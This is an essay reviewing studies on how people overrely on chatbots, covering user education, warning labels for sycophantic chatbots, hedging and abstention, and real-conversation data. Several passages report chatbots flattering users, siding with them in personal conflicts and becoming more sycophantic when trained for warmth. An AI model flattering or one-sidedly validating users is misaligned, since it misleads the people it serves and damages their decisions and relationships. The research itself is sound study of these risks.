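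People who rated their own knowledge of chatbots highly did better when the chatbot was wrong and not significantly worse when it was right. Teaching people about chatbots might therefore help, but a short lesson may not be enough. In a 2025 experiment by Puppart and Aru, high school students read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. They followed its wrong advice about as often as other students did, and ignored its right advice more often than the others.

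More specific information seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which people learned what kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong. They got better at spotting its errors and deciding when to rely on it, in three kinds of task. A voter can tell what to look up from "This chatbot often gets local registration deadlines wrong," but not from "This chatbot can make mistakes," which applies equally to every sentence. Forcing people to check can also work, as it did in Liao and Sundar's experiment, but people wouldn't put up with it for every answer.

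### Warning people about flattery

Laws could require companies to warn people about flattering chatbots, and legislators in California and New York have considered labels for social chatbots. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, published in June 2026, tested such labels on 2,610 people. Each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o that was instructed to take their side. One group saw no label, while the others saw a banner throughout the conversation. The mildest banner stated only that the chatbot was an AI and not human. A stronger one added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the strongest also warned of harm to relationships and well-being.

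The mildest label had no detectable effect. The other two made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But people who saw these labels were about as convinced they were in the right as people who didn't, and were no more willing to apologize or make amends.

I think the labels had very little effect on either people's opinion of the chatbot or its influence on them. They lowered trust and perceived objectivity by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The two stronger labels also made people feel slightly less in the right, by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. These last two effects weren't statistically significant, but they are nearly as large as some that were, and the data can't rule out a reduction of about 0.2. So the study shows that labels are weak protection, but it gives less clear support for the researchers' conclusion that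 labels can change what people think of a chatbot without changing its influence on them.

Knowing about flattery may fail to protect people for several reasons. The labels didn't make people feel any less understood or cared for, and the flattery may work through that feeling. People also tend to think others are more easily influenced than themselves, so they may believe the label but assume it applies to someone else. Or the label may make them feel they now understand the chatbot and needn't worry.

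Another reason is that a label can't supply the other side of the story. Suppose a man complains to a chatbot about his sister, and it gives him three reasons why he was right to be angry. If he reads the label and ignores the chatbot's verdict, he still has three reasons in his favor and none in hers. This fits the earlier experiments in which one-sided facts did more than praise to change people's minds. Researchers could test this explanation by adding the other person's likely view to the label. If that worked where the label alone didn't, people had been missing information rather than failing to be suspicious.

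### Changing the model

If models make fewer errors, readers have fewer to detect. Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalize wrong answers more than "I don't know" would push models in this direction. Avoiding errors would still mean losing some right answers, but the model would separate right answers from wrong ones, and it may do this better than its users. Gemini 4 Argon's low error rate suggests that a model can do this well, whereas people who saw ordinary advice in Bo and colleagues' experiment followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice.

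It is less certain what users would do if a chatbot often declined to answer. Some would look up the answer, but others would ask a chatbot that guesses.

A model could also hedge its answers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes an attempt to make a small model, Qwen3-4B, hedge by turning up internal features that are active when it expresses uncertainty. Another AI judged that the model then sounded less certain. The change was small for probable things and didn't grow as the researchers turned the features up further, but it kept growing for improbable things. Users need hedging that increases mainly where doubt is justified, but the test involved no users, and an improbable event is not the same as a wrong answer.

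The researchers who studied labels also call for changes to the model, such as presenting several points of view or asking questions before taking a side, but they did not test any. There is better evidence that training can make the problem worse. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher reported in 2026 that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Combined with Yazan and colleagues' result, this means that warmth can both produce more wrong answers and make people agree with them. Telling a model to be accurate, as Costello and colleagues did, is easier than retraining it but may do little about guesses.

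Companies may hesitate to make these changes because users may not like them. Naveed and Fain's participants were less satisfied with the accurate assistant than with the flattering ones. All three of Bo and colleagues' measures made people rate the advice as less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate. A company that chose versions by user ratings would have rejected all of these changes, including the disclaimer that improved people's decisions on the logic questions.

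But users like some of the features that help them. Kim and colleagues' participants thought answers with links were better justified and more useful than answers without them, and the links also made them less likely to accept errors. A company therefore has a commercial reason to provide links, but it would have the same reason to provide impressive-looking links that don't support the answer.

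### Evidence from real use

Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied real conversations instead, most of them with ChatGPT and other well-known chatbots between 2023 and 2025. They used a language model to classify 489,283 user replies by whether the user accepted the chatbot's previous answer, asked for support for it, or disputed it. When there was something to check, users questioned or disputed it in 28.7% of their replies. This figure leaves out people who stopped writing or looked the answer up without mentioning it.

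Users were slightly more likely to question an answer if it expressed uncertainty. Relative to accepting the answer, they were about 10% more likely to ask for support and 4% more likely to dispute it. These differences are much smaller than the increase from 4% to 96% in the experiment on wording, though a user can distrust an answer without replying.

About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The software that detected these appeals was often wrong, so the true share of answers with one may be nearer 21%. The records may also have lost some links. Even so, most users who read that "research shows" something apparently had no link to follow.

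Users were more likely to question answers that contained a link, but this may be because skeptical users had asked for one. Biswas and Lin also didn't test whether the answers were right, so we can't tell from their data whether hedging or links helped anyone reject the wrong ones.

Bo and colleagues cite a study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance in a real class. The disclaimers on commercial chatbots are hard to evaluate because everyone sees them, so there is no comparison group. The evidence for highlighting, implied answers, uncertainty diagrams and flattery labels comes only from experiments. The closest thing to real-world evidence for changing models is the sharp drop in Spiralist posts after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, but the craze was already fading by then.

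Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that measuring overreliance should be central to developing and releasing language models. Companies are best placed to measure it. On questions with known answers, they could show links or hedged answers to a random half of their users, then count how many people in each half acted on a wrong answer.
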